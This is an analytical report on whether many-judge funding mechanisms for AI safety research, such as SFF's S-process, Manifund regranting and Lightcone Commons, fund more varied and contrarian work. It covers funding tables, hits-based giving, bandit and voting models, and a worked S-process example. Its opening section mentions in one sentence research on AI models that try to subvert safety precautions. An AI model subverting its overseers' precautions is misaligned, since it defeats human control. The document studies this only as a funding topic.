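# Regranting, the S-process and other many-judge funding for AI safety research: do they widen the search?

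## What are these funding mechanisms, and how much money do they move?

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through misuse or by acting in ways their makers did not intend. Some of it is like ordinary engineering. Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, studies how to keep precautions working even when an AI model tries to subvert them, and Percy Liang at Stanford created Cybench, a test of a model's cybersecurity risk. Other work is closer to mathematics or public policy. Companies have comparatively weak commercial incentives to pay for this research, as Coefficient Giving argues in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, so much of the money comes from philanthropy. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is by far the largest funder. It mostly spends the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and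 Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures.

Philanthropists fund this research through grants, which are sums given for a stated purpose that they do not expect back. Grant sizes vary enormously. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $160m for one new research organisation, Resolution, while BlueDot Impact, a training charity, was making grants that started at $100. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of who funds the field, reports both figures.

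Researchers disagree about what would make AI safe, and serious answers tend to grow into research agendas, lines of work each built on one such view. People who work on interpretability think we could trust a model more if we understood the computation inside it. People who work on agent foundations think the field first needs a mathematical theory of how goal-directed systems reason. Nobody yet knows which agendas will matter, so a funder can either fund what looks best today (exploitation) or fund options whose value is uncertain in order to learn about them (exploration). The hard case for any funder is the contrarian project, which most judges, or the largest funder, would decline but at least one informed judge wants to fund. The judge has to be informed because almost any idea appeals to someone.

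### Many judges, or many funds

Funding can involve many judges in two ways. A single fund can give each of many judges some say over its money, or many funds can operate side by side, each with its own small staff, so that an applicant turned down by one can try another. Judges within a single fund all depend on the same donor and rules. Separate funds remove that dependence, but they may still hire people who think alike.

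Neither differs quite as sharply from a big foundation as its advocates suggest. Manifund counts 43 Coefficient Giving staff on AI-focused teams, and a typical grant there now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Coefficient Giving therefore already has a fair number of judges, but they work to one organisation's strategy and cost-effectiveness bar, and answer mostly to one pair of donors.

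The S-process belongs to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which started in 2019 with money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Judges, whom SFF calls Recommenders, estimate how much good each additional dollar to each applicant would do. The donor, or Funder, rates the Recommenders in a similar way, and software turns all these estimates into grant amounts. Twelve Recommenders took part in 2025, according to SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The round at the end of 2019 distributed $2.01m, according to SFF's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, compared with roughly $64m for the main round of 2026. In July 2026 Oliver Habryka launched a similar mechanism, described in his *Lightcone Commons* (2026). It opens much the same procedure to any number of donors, none of whom can block another's grant.

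In regranting, a donor or program gives someone a budget, and that person, the regrantor, decides which grants to make with it. Regrantors usually have other jobs, often in AI safety itself. The best-known program is Manifund's, which has run every year since 2023. Thirteen regrantors gave away $2m through it in 2025, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026).

Manifund is also an open platform where anyone can post a public project proposal or donate to one, so the number of possible judges has no fixed limit. Regrantors look for projects on the same site.

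Small funds may have only one judge each, so any variety they add comes from having several such funds. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager, runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) with about one full-time post. The Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026, has one full-time head.

### Where the money goes

The table gives Manifund's figures as of 1 November 2026. The second column, added for this report, groups the entries by who makes the decision. A dash means Manifund has no figure.

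| Funder | Who chooses | Given in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Own staff | $409m | 232 | $1bn |
| OpenAI Foundation | Own staff | $0 | 0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | Own staff, advising donors | $60m | – | $200m |
| Macroscopic | Own staff | $30m | – | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | Own staff | – | – | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Many judges | $35m | 88 | $64m |
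| Lightcone Commons | Many judges | $0 | 0 | $45m |
| AISTOF | Small fund | about $15m | – | $40m |
| Schmidt Sciences | Own staff | $10m | 27 | $20m |
| BlueDot Impact | Small fund | $0 | 0 | $11m |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Small fund | – | – | about $10m |
| Manifund | Many judges | $6m | 144 | $8m |
| Transformative AI Fund | Small fund | $1.2m | 20 | $4m |
| Sum of the rows | | about $566m | | about $1,852m |

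The three many-judge routes, SFF, Lightcone Commons and Manifund, account for about $41m (7%) of the 2025 total and about $117m (6%) of the 2026 total. Adding the four small funds brings the share to roughly a tenth in both years. The money moved by the many-judge routes nearly triples, but their share slips a little because the large foundations are growing at least as fast. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352m to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, three times what the many-judge routes expect to move in the whole year.

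Diversity among funders is growing faster than many-judge funding. Funders other than Coefficient Giving supplied 28% of the total in 2025 and should supply 46% in 2026. Most of that increase comes from organisations with professional staff, such as the OpenAI Foundation and Longview. A researcher looking for money at the end of 2026 has more funders to apply to than a year before, but most of the big ones use a conventional grantmaking team.

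Counting grants instead of dollars gives a very different picture. SFF made 88 grants in 2025 and Manifund's users funded 144 projects, which together come to 232, exactly the number Manifund lists for Coefficient Giving, on a tenth of the money. The average works out at about $1.8m for Coefficient Giving, $390,000 for SFF and $41,000 for Manifund. If exploration means trying many things cheaply, the many-judge routes do much more of it than their share of dollars suggests. (The match is partly luck. Coefficient Giving keeps adding back-dated grants to its public list, and a project on Manifund may have several donors.)

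All these figures are rough, as Manifund acknowledges. Some money appears in two rows. AISTOF made $1.75m of its 2025 grants through Manifund, Coefficient Giving is a large donor to BlueDot, and the Long-Term Future Fund is distributing about $2m of its remaining money through Lightcone Commons. Several of the 2026 entries are little better than informed guesses. The $250m for the OpenAI Foundation is an estimate based on announcements by the foundation, which has not yet published a list of its AI grants. Longview's $200m comes from hiring materials that it has since taken down. The $45m for Lightcone Commons covers a first round with no published results, and Habryka forecast $15m to $25m at launch. SFF's $64m excludes three smaller themed rounds that are still pending.

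Not all of this money goes to AI safety. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts AI's share at about $29m of the $34.33m that SFF recommended in 2025. Coefficient Giving's $409m includes an $85m fund for global catastrophic risks in general, but its public list omits some large AI grants. The estimate for 2026 is firmer because it comes from Luke Muehlhauser, who leads one of the teams that make the grants. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), he expected about $1bn of AI grants from Good Ventures alone.

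None of these corrections changes the order of magnitude. Counting only SFF's AI grants lowers the many-judge share for 2025 to about 6%, and excluding the OpenAI Foundation raises the 2026 share to about 7%. But Moskovitz supplied $29m of SFF's $63m in 2026, so money that passes through different judges does not always come from different donors.

### The case for plurality

When one funder supplies most of a field's money, work that it overlooks is likely to go unfunded. Coefficient Giving acknowledges this about its own funding in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), which says that other funders "can correct our blind spots and make new bets". As an example, it says that Coefficient Giving's staff had been slow to act on the view that better AI models were raising the returns to technical safety work, and were glad that AISTOF, a much smaller fund with about one employee,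 had been funding some of this work in the meantime.

They also estimated that they could usually point outside donors to opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' own marginal AI safety spending. This only partly supports the case for more varied judgment. Some of the gap arises because certain grantees, such as conservative policy groups, are a poor fit for Good Ventures, and because many organisations want less of their budget to come from one source. For those reasons, a second donor would be useful even if it agreed with Coefficient Giving about everything.

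Jack Lewars, who runs an advisory firm for large donors, makes the fullest argument for having several large funders in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026). Lewars considers funding over-concentrated when nobody else could replace a grantee's majority funder if that funder walked away, which is the case for many grantees. This affects what people propose. Lewars recalls strategy meetings in which organisations asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" Lewars also argues that several smart people in separate organisations hedge against one another's mistakes better than the same people in one office. But Lewars wants only a handful of large professional funders, probably fewer than fifteen, because with hundreds, a harmful project is more likely to find one optimistic enough to back it. The argument therefore only partly supports a program that gives budgets to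 dozens of individuals.

The case for part-time judges rests more on what individuals know. Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will beat a professional's last $100,000, because each of them has noticed a few good opportunities through work or friends that a central office would not see. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who has judged four SFF rounds, argues in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that large regranting organisations become bureaucratic and make correlated mistakes, and that new donors who rely on the usual choices miss weird or small opportunities.

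Most of these advocates have a stake in the answer. Lewars declares a conflict of interest, Manifund was raising money for its regranting program, and Lightcone Commons pays its judges, including Mowshowitz, 2% of the money they direct. Coefficient Giving would also like to advise the new donors, but its testimony carries more weight because it admits a weakness.

### Two claims to test

The first claim is that many-judge routes fund more varied and more contrarian research. Variety alone would be weak evidence, because a fund that chose grantees at random would also have a varied portfolio. The claim would have better support if many-judge grants were spread over more research agendas than Coefficient Giving's, after adjusting for size, and if informed judges backed projects that Coefficient Giving had declined or never seen. The strongest evidence would be signs that some of those projects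 turned out to be worth the money. Heavy overlap between the lists of grantees, or judges repeatedly picking the same projects as one another, would count against the claim.

Early evidence on whether these mechanisms widen the search is limited and mixed. In the discussion under the 2026 post, Muehlhauser said that many of the latest grantees of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) were unfamiliar to him and that many were existing Coefficient Giving grantees. SFF's 2025 results show that judges differed widely on some applicants. One group of three Recommenders allocated $1,561,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field, while a group of six allocated $46,000 and another group of three allocated nothing. These differences may not only reflect disagreement about merit, because a judge has less reason to add money to a project that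 others have already funded.

Advocates say much less about the second claim, that these routes drop failing projects sooner. Manifund gives bigger budgets to regrantors who make good grants, and Habryka encourages donors to do the same on Lightcone Commons. Favoring better judges may improve the next batch of grants, but it does not stop money going to a project that has already failed. EA Funds, which runs the Transformative AI Fund, wants early-stage funding to tolerate failure because it expects most grants to return little and an occasional big success to make up for the rest, but tolerating failure does not ensure that funders notice it promptly.

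The two claims are also in tension, because a rejected project can go to another funder whether or not the rejection was right. Evidence for the second claim would have to show how long after the first clear signs of trouble a project received its last grant, and whether that interval is shorter here than at a large foundation. Published reviews that led to a refusal would support the claim, as would cases where regrantors reviewed their old grants and declined to renew them. A project that two funders dropped and a third then funded for years would be strong evidence against it, unless the third funder turned out to be right.

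## Why might many judges explore more than one?

A funder has more reason to want judges who disagree when the best grants are worth much more than the ordinary ones. If a handful of grants do nearly all the good, missing one can be worse than funding a dozen failures, and a committee that turns down strange proposals may be turning down the best ones. A careful committee that avoids mistakes will do well if most grants do about the same amount of good.

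### Hits-based giving

In a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky argued that much of the best philanthropy has this lopsided shape. He called the resulting approach hits-based giving, which means accepting that most grants will achieve little because a few large successes may make up for the rest. He considered a $1m grant certain to prevent 500 deaths exactly as good as a $1m grant with a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. He thought work that was more than 90% likely to fail could still be worth supporting.

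The evidence for the lopsided shape is historical. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the agricultural research behind the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick paid for early work on the contraceptive pill. Karnofsky concedes in a footnote that a list of famous successes doesn't show how many similar bets failed. He replies that these donors were already among the most prominent in their fields, so the examples don't come from a huge pool. That weakens the objection a little, but nobody had counted the failures.

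Karnofsky objects to consensus because he thinks a compromise among many people with different perspectives will probably be defensible but not extraordinary. The person who sees something special in a project often relies on years of context that colleagues lack and that no memo can convey. He therefore wanted as few people as possible making each decision.

This is an argument against making judges agree, not against having many of them. Karnofsky preferred a world in which individuals pursue ideas that excite them, and the better ideas gain support as they prove themselves, to one in which everyone decides beforehand what to pursue. A regranting program fits that preference better than the foundation did, since the foundation's long-term goal was to let the single best-informed staff member largely determine the grants for each cause. An applicant who failed to convince that person would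 have nobody else at the foundation to try.

The obvious worry about hits-based giving is that it can excuse any failure. Its supporters expect most grants to fail, and Karnofsky adds that the best ones will often look overconfident and underinformed to outsiders. A critic who points to a failed or baffling grant has therefore found only what the theory predicts. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Wildeford (2016) proposed the natural remedy of counting the hits and offered $1,500 to anyone who would carry out the study.

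Karnofsky defended the hits-based mentality by distinguishing it from arrogance. Someone with this mentality admits doubt, studies the case against the idea and keeps to ordinary ethics. These habits make a funder more careful, but a careful funder can still back projects that fail. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, the current statement of the policy, describes an approach that is easier to test. Staff do not fund a project if they are unsure what success would look like, and they record forecasts and check them later. The document lists disappointments, including gene-drive research that has not yet saved anyone from malaria, and concedes that the foundation's models and intuitions are probably too optimistic more often than too pessimistic. But it gives no overall hit rate, so an outsider cannot tell whether the hits have made up for the misses.

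### Research funding as a bandit problem

Statisticians study a simplified version of the funder's problem called the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. A gambler faces several machines whose average payoffs are unknown and plays them one at a time. Each play earns something and teaches the gambler about that machine. Always playing the machine that has paid best so far is a mistake, because it can lead the gambler to abandon a good machine that happens to pay badly on its first few tries. For a research funder, the machines are research agendas and the plays are grants.

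One well-known solution, the upper-confidence rule, gives each option a bonus for being unfamiliar. In a standard version, the gambler computes for each option

average payoff so far + √(2 ln *t* / *n*)

where *t* is the total number of plays and *n* is the number of plays of that option, and then picks the highest score. Suppose a funder has made 100 grants, scoring each as a success or a failure. Eighty went to interpretability and 30% succeeded, while 20 went to agent foundations and 20% succeeded. Interpretability scores 0.30 + 0.34 = 0.64 and agent foundations scores 0.20 + 0.68 = 0.88, so the next grant goes to agent foundations despite its worse record. If it keeps disappointing, its bonus shrinks and the money moves back.

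Thompson sampling gets a similar result by drawing at random. The funder keeps a probability distribution over each agenda's true success rate, draws one value from each distribution, and funds the agenda with the higher value. If the funder had the same records and started with no opinion about either agenda, agent foundations would have the higher value about one time in five, so it would get about a fifth of the next grants. That share roughly matches the chance that it is the better agenda.

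Many judges may do something like this without meaning to. If each of ten judges funds a personal favorite, and two of them favor agent foundations, it gets a fifth of the money. Their disagreement has a similar effect to the random draw, but only if the spread of their opinions roughly matches the real uncertainty, which is not guaranteed. Judges who have all read the same few essays will spread their money too narrowly. A single foundation could also do this deliberately by reserving a share of its budget for agendas it thinks are probably wrong, although its staff would then have to recommend grants they do not believe in.

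A funder of AI safety research can make little direct use of the formulas, because they assume that the gambler sees the payoff soon after each play. If results take three years, the funder must make three years of grants on old information. An upper-confidence rule that updates only when results arrive would send all of those grants to the same agenda. Thompson sampling works better with such delays because it keeps spreading the money across agendas until results arrive, as would a group of judges with differing views.

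Noise is a worse problem, especially if hits are rare. Suppose 4% of the grants in one agenda produce a hit and 2% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a funder would need about 1,100 results from each agenda. The funders with grant counts in Manifund's table made 511 grants in 2025 across all agendas, so no one will learn which agenda has the higher hit rate by counting hits.

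Some payoffs, such as a disaster averted by interpretability research, never become visible. Funders have to use substitutes such as papers, hires, or whether an AI company adopts a method. Choosing among these requires a view on what would make AI safe, which is where the research agendas differ. Two judges can therefore reasonably draw opposite conclusions from the same record for years. A funder also can't always return to an option later, as a gambler can, because a team that loses its funding tends to disperse. The bandit model gives a good reason to spend something extra on information, but in this field funders can't use it to work out how much.

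### What one enthusiastic judge is worth

The simplest way to turn disagreement into exploration is the champion rule, which funds a project if any one judge wants it strongly enough. Suppose each of ten judges would independently back a contrarian project with probability 0.1. A judge deciding alone would fund it 10% of the time. All ten would decline it about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), so the champion rule would fund it about 65% of the time. A majority rule would require at least six votes, which the project would get about 0.01% of the time.

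When one judge's backing is enough, weak projects can get funded too. Suppose the judges have some skill, so each has only a 0.02 probability of backing a given weak project. If ten judges decide independently, the chance that at least one backs it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%. Weak projects may also greatly outnumber strong ones. The table shows the outcome for 1,000 applications, of which 20 are strong.

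| Rule | Strong projects funded (of 20) | Weak projects funded (of 980) | Strong share of grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 2.0 | 20 | 9% |
| Any one of ten | 13.0 | 179 | 7% |
| At least two of ten | 5.3 | 16 | 25% |
| Majority of ten | almost 0 | almost 0 | – |

Under the champion rule, the ten judges find over six times as many strong projects as a lone judge, but they make nine times as many grants, and a slightly smaller share of those are good. With a fixed budget, the advantage disappears. If the ten judges split the lone judge's 22 grants between them, and each picks at random from the projects they like, they will also find about two strong projects. They will beat the lone judge only if each can tell which of the projects they like are best, or if they make smaller grants. Manifund counts on the first of these when it gives budgets to part-time judges. Splitting the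 budget also helps over time, since a lone judge with fixed tastes will decline the same unusual project every year.

When a project needs a second supporter, the ten judges fund more strong projects and fewer weak ones than a single judge does, with about the same number of grants, because two independent people seldom make the same mistake. All these figures assume that the judges are independent. If they share friends and information, the results of every version of the ten-judge rule move closer to those of a single judge.

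A fund that relies on its most enthusiastic judge will also tend to overestimate what projects are worth. Suppose a project is worth $100,000 and ten judges estimate its value with no overall bias, but with errors that have a standard deviation of $50,000. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest of the ten estimates will average about $177,000. With a hundred judges, it will average about $225,000. Auction theorists call this the winner's curse, because the winning bidder is usually one who overestimated the prize. The highest estimate reflects the judge's error as well as their insight, and that error tends to grow as judges are added, so a fund should discount the top estimate more heavily when it has more judges.

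People seem to apply some of this discount unprompted. In Piezunka and Schilke's *The Dual Function of Organizational Structure*, 140 people in a class voted on whether their teams should invest in nine start-ups. Those who knew that a single yes would commit the team voted yes 2.86 times on average, compared with 3.89 times when the team needed two. The effect also appeared among experienced professionals, and was weaker when teams talked before voting. The paper reports that when Draper Fisher Jurvetson, a venture capital firm, began letting one partner's vote trigger an investment, it found its partners much less inclined to vote yes. If ten grantmakers grew cautious in the same proportion, the 65% in the example above would fall to about 53%. This caution helps guard against the winner's curse, but it also means that a fund that adopts a champion rule will become less adventurous than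 the arithmetic suggests.

Venture capital is the best place to look for the champion rule in use. For *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation*, Malenko, Nanda and colleagues (2020) surveyed 55 of the largest American firms, and 35 responded. For seed investments, the earliest kind, 60% let one partner go ahead regardless of what the others thought, and another 30% did so unless somebody vetoed the deal. For later investments, the firms mostly wanted a majority or a consensus. *Catching outliers*, the later version of the paper, reports that the firms said they use the champion rule to catch outliers.

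The paper also models why this might be sensible. A start-up's value is the sum of many characteristics, such as its technology, market and team, and each partner can judge only one of them. If the characteristics follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are rare but not negligible, an outstanding company usually owes its value to one extraordinary characteristic and is mediocre in the rest. Most partners will then be unimpressed, and only one will see why the company is valuable. In a numerical example with five partners and 25 investments, the chance of at least one tenfold return is 55.7% under the champion rule, 20.2% under a majority rule and 15% under a unanimity rule.

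A second signature is useful in the table because the table assumes that all ten judges assess the same quality and differ only in their errors, which makes a second yes good evidence. In the venture capital model, requiring one can do harm, because the second partner is looking at something else and that partner's lack of interest is no evidence about what the champion saw. Which assumption fits AI safety research better probably varies by project. Several judges can check whether an evaluation of a model's cybersecurity risk is competent work, but only one of them may be able to tell whether a strange piece of mathematics bears on how agents reason.

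The same model gives the clearest reason to want more judges. When the characteristics that matter outnumber the partners, the chance that the champion rule catches an extreme outlier equals the share of those characteristics that at least one partner can assess. Five partners who cover five of 20 characteristics would catch a quarter of the outliers, and ten who cover ten would catch half. Adding a partner improves the chance only if that partner can assess a characteristic the others can't.

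Malenko and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary voting does better with thin-tailed distributions, such as the normal bell curve, because outstanding projects then tend to be good at many things. The example also exaggerates the rule's advantage by assuming that the partners' information is independent. The rule fails if partners push pet projects, because it lets a partner who gains personally from an investment make it alone. This is a concern in AI safety, a small field in which many judges know the applicants.

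Direct evidence on performance is mixed. *How do Venture Capitalists (actually) make investment decisions?* (Fitzgerald and Ray, 2025) uses a large start-up accelerator's internal records, covering over 7,000 applicants and 18,500 scores, to work out how the fund would have performed under different decision rules. Consensus picked better companies on average, while relying on a single champion gave much more variable results and may have been better at finding exceptional companies. Judges who shared a founder's gender, ethnicity or schooling scored the same company 8% to 11% higher at the first stage, and their scores predicted its later performance less well. This preference appeared mainly when judges worked alone. Some of what looks like a champion's private insight is therefore probably a preference for similar founders, and discussion with colleagues removes part of it.

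### How scientists divide their labor

Philosophers of science have similarly asked why researchers who follow the evidence don't all work on the most promising theory. Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that a community can do better when some of its members pursue a less promising one. Suppose ten researchers would have a 60% chance of solving a problem if they all worked on agenda A. If only five worked on A, their chance would fall to 50%, but the other five would have a 30% chance with agenda B. If the two efforts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.5 × 0.7), or 65%, so the group does better by splitting up even though everyone agrees that A is more promising.

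Researchers who care only about being on the right track will still all choose A. The lecture slides *Network Models in Philosophy of Science* (2013) summarize Kitcher's result that scientists who seek fame may make science more successful than those who seek only truth. In the example, ten researchers working on A have a 60% chance of success and share the credit, so each has an expected share of 6%. If one person working alone on B would have a 10% chance of success and keep all the credit, somebody will switch.

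Michael Strevens extended the idea in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). Science gives nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, even if the runner-up was only a week behind. Strevens argues that this custom spreads effort across research programs in the way that most benefits society, since a second discovery of the same thing adds little. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) objects that this defence assumes findings hold up when others repeat them, and that rewarding only the first discoverer discourages anyone from checking.

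If these models apply to grantmaking, judges should spread out when they gain by backing a success that others missed. Manifund encourages this by giving successful regrantors bigger budgets, if it can recognize success. The percentage that Lightcone Commons pays rewards a judge for attracting donors, who may or may not want something unusual.

Kitcher and Strevens say little about how scientists learn from one another's results. Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, studied this with a computer simulation, in effect a bandit problem with many gamblers. Each scientist uses whichever of two methods currently seems better and shares the results with some of the others. If the better method has a run of bad luck early on and everyone hears about it at once, everyone may abandon it, and then no new data can correct the mistake. If the results spread slowly,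 a few scientists keep using it long enough to show that the bad results were a fluke. Communities whose members knew less about their colleagues' results were therefore more reliable in some settings, though they took longer to reach an answer.

In a second paper, from 2010, Zollman found that stubbornness can have the same effect as poor communication. Scientists who start out with extreme beliefs keep an unpopular theory alive because a few bad results do not change their minds. Either feature helps by itself, but when both are present the disagreement never ends and the community fails to settle on the truth. Zollman concluded that a community needs transient diversity, disagreement that lasts long enough to test the alternatives and then stops.

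Later work has weakened the case for limiting communication. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) varied the model's settings and found that having fewer connections helps mainly when learning is hard, with few scientists, little data and two nearly equal methods. In other settings, more communication is harmless or better. Real communities can rarely tell which settings describe them, so this model is not a good enough reason to cut off contact between grantmakers.

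The broader idea has held up better. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many apparently different ways of improving group decisions work by keeping a variety of solutions under consideration for longer. But *Theory-choice, transient diversity and the efficiency of scientific inquiry* questions whether this transient diversity is what makes inquiry efficient. And in the simulations in *Value of cognitive diversity in science* (Pöyhönen, 2017), diversity helps only when the problem is difficult enough.

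AI safety probably counts as difficult in this sense. Some agendas have only a few dozen researchers, and their results are hard to interpret. That puts the field closer to the cases in the model where slow communication and stubborn minorities help. But Zollman's trade-off between accuracy and speed also matters, because a community gains little from reaching the right answer in 15 years if it needed the answer in five.

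### When plurality should help

The first requirement is that payoffs are heavily skewed, as they are in venture capital. Malenko and colleagues analysed 8,603 financing rounds and found that nearly half returned nothing. Among seed investments, three quarters returned nothing, while the top 1% returned at least 125 times the money invested. In later rounds, the top 1% returned at least 20 times. AI safety funders have no comparable figures, and their payoffs are probably more skewed for some kinds of grant than for others. The results of a training program in its sixth year are fairly predictable, so the case for relying on a lone champion is weak. The case is stronger for someone's first six months on an untested idea, which is also where small grants from regrantors are most useful.

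The judges must also know different things, which depends partly on who is recruited. Ten interpretability researchers may all be excellent judges of interpretability without making any other agenda more likely to be funded.

Start-up investing is a poor guide to the downside of grants, because a failed start-up loses its investors only their money, while a grant can do active harm. *Hits or misses based giving* uses this difference to argue against the whole approach. Coefficient Giving gives the example of a clumsy advocacy campaign that sets back the policy it was meant to promote. Lewars's worry about over-optimistic funders applies equally to judges, so the champion rule suits work whose worst outcome is a year of research that nobody uses much better than it suits lobbying, or research that might speed up dangerous capabilities.

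Finally, somebody has to be able to stop funding a cause when it looks less promising. Open Philanthropy's work on criminal justice reform shows how slowly that can happen even with a single funder. Karnofsky's 2016 essay used this work as a model of deferring to one well-informed person, Chloe Cockburn, and the foundation described its entry into the field as largely a bet on her. Sempere (2022), in *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy's Bet On Criminal Justice Reform*, counts about $200m of grants between 2013 and 2021. In mid-2019 the foundation wrote that GiveWell's recommended global health charities were becoming harder to beat, which made causes like this one look less promising. The foundation made several of its largest criminal justice grants in the following months. It left the field in 2021, giving $50m to a new organization that took over the work.

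Sempere estimates that systemic reform cost between $1,300 and $290,000 per year of healthy life gained, compared with $90 to $800 for distributing malaria nets. Sempere is fairly sure that the foundation could have seen this and acted on it sooner. The estimate is rough, leaving out reoffending and the cost of imprisonment, and Sempere admits to not knowing the research literature well. The foundation may also have been paying partly for what it would learn. But it eventually reached a similar conclusion about cost-effectiveness, and took at least two years to act on it.

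A champion is badly placed to make that call, because they argued for the project and usually know the people whose jobs depend on it. The venture capital firms address this with two sets of rules. One partner's enthusiasm is enough for seed money, but a company that comes back for more usually has to convince several other partners.

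## How does the S-process turn disagreement into grants?

The venture capital firms mostly keep the champion rule for seed money, but the S-process applies it to grants of any size. *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) describes a system built to favor projects that at least one Recommender is excited to fund over projects that every Recommender is excited to fund. Recommenders who dislike a grant cannot stop it, but they can publicly disown it, and SFF then marks it with an asterisk. In 2024 the Charter Cities Institute got a recommendation of $119,000 with two asterisks beside its name. The main safeguard is that each Recommender directs only a share of the money, so one who is wrong about a project can waste no more than that share.

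### A round from start to finish

Mowshowitz wrote the fullest public account of a round after serving as a Recommender in late 2021, when SFF gave away $9.6m. Tallinn first asked people he thought would be good judges whether they wanted to take part. He then chose the final group partly at random and partly by a few rules of thumb, such as including varied perspectives and mixing new and returning judges.

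After reading through the applications, the Recommenders declared their conflicts of interest, and the group voted on those conflicts at its first meeting. A Recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but could not join the discussion or fund the applicant. Mowshowitz thought this mattered less than one might expect, because an applicant needs only one keen judge. If a friend on the panel has to step aside, another Recommender can often support the application instead.

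Each Recommender then gave every applicant a marginal value function, which estimates how much good each further dollar would do. In 2021 this took three settings: the value of the first dollar, the point at which more money would be useless, and the curvature of the line between them. The software compares a Recommender's estimates only with that person's other estimates, so the units are arbitrary and a Recommender can't direct more money by doubling every number. The curves can't rise as funding increases, which keeps them simple but makes it hard to describe a project that is worthless below $300,000 and excellent above it. One applicant, called "hold", was imaginary, and any money allocated to it went back to the Funder for later rounds.

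The group held four long meetings, one of them optional. The software shows where Recommenders disagree most, and they voted on which discussions would be most useful. They could change their numbers until the end of the last meeting, so they spent most of the later discussion on cases where changing someone's mind would change a grant. They did not have to agree, and a skeptic could lower a grant only by persuading its supporters.

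The Funder rates the Recommenders in the same way, with a curve for each one showing how valuable it would be to entrust them with each further dollar. The software then allocates the money in simulated steps of $1,000. It gives each $1,000 to the Recommender whose next dollar the Funder values most, then passes it to the applicant whose next dollar that Recommender values most. It updates both curves and repeats until the money runs out. In late 2021 the most heavily weighted Recommender directed about twice as much as the least heavily weighted one. The "S" stands for simulation, because everyone can see what would happen under many settings before any real money moves. In recent rounds the Funder could also adjust the final amounts by hand.

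This core has changed little since 2021, but SFF has changed much of the process around it. SFF ran two rounds a year from 2020 to 2023, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, and now runs one main round a year plus some smaller themed ones. A round takes six to eight months. Recommenders could once choose to consider late applications, but SFF now holds these for the next round. It also requires Recommenders to skim every application that has already won a Speculation Grant. A separate group of about 40 budget holders can make these fast grants before the round.

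### A worked example

Suppose two Recommenders, A and B, have $100,000 each. A thinks the first dollar to project P would do 10 units of good, and that the value of each further dollar falls in a straight line to zero at $100,000. B thinks the same about project R. Neither sees any value in the other's favorite. Both value the first dollar to project Q at 6 units, with the value of further dollars falling to zero at $200,000.

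At first both judges ignore Q. A puts $40,000 into P and B puts $40,000 into R, and by then the next dollar to either favorite is worth 6, the same as the first dollar to Q. From there each judge splits the money between a favorite and Q so that the next dollar is worth the same in both. If P and R each end up with *p* thousand dollars, Q gets the remaining 200 − 2*p*, and the two values match when

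10(1 − *p*/100) = 6(1 − (200 − 2*p*)/200)

This gives *p* = 62.5. The table compares that result with two other ways of combining the same opinions.

| Rule | P | R | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-taking, as in the S-process | $62,500 | $62,500 | $75,000 |
| Average the two judges | about $45,000 | about $45,000 | about $109,000 |
| Fund only what both support | $0 | $0 | $200,000 |

Under averaging, the first dollar to P is worth only 5, so Q gets money first. Requiring agreement does worst, because Q keeps getting money until the last dollar does no good, while two projects that someone thinks are excellent get nothing.

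Whether turn-taking or averaging does more good depends on whose estimates are right. If the truth about each project lies at the average of the two opinions, averaging does about 4% more good. A and B would also both prefer the averaged result by their own estimates, because turn-taking leaves Q short of money. B values each dollar A gives to Q, but A's curve doesn't include that value. If the more enthusiastic judge is right about each project, turn-taking produces the best possible split, and averaging loses about 4%. The S-process's use of turn-taking is therefore a bet that B values P at zero because B can't see what A sees, as in the venture capital model of partners who each understand a different part of a company. If A is mistaken about P, turn-taking wastes $62,500 on it and averaging wastes $45,000.

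A champion can get a project funded even if the Funder trusts someone else more. If the Funder trusted A much more than B, and gave A $150,000 and B $50,000, R would still get $50,000 because B would give it the full amount. P would get about $65,000 and Q about $85,000.

Recommenders can game the process somewhat. If A pretends to like Q a little less, the software sends more of B's money to Q and frees some of A's for P. In this example A gains less than half a percent, and Mowshowitz reported that his fellow Recommenders tried to cooperate and did not misstate their preferences in this way.

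### What the formula rewards

Mowshowitz was more worried about applicants. His account lists what an organisation should do to get money, with asking for a lot near the top. He said these were not the things he would like organisations to do.

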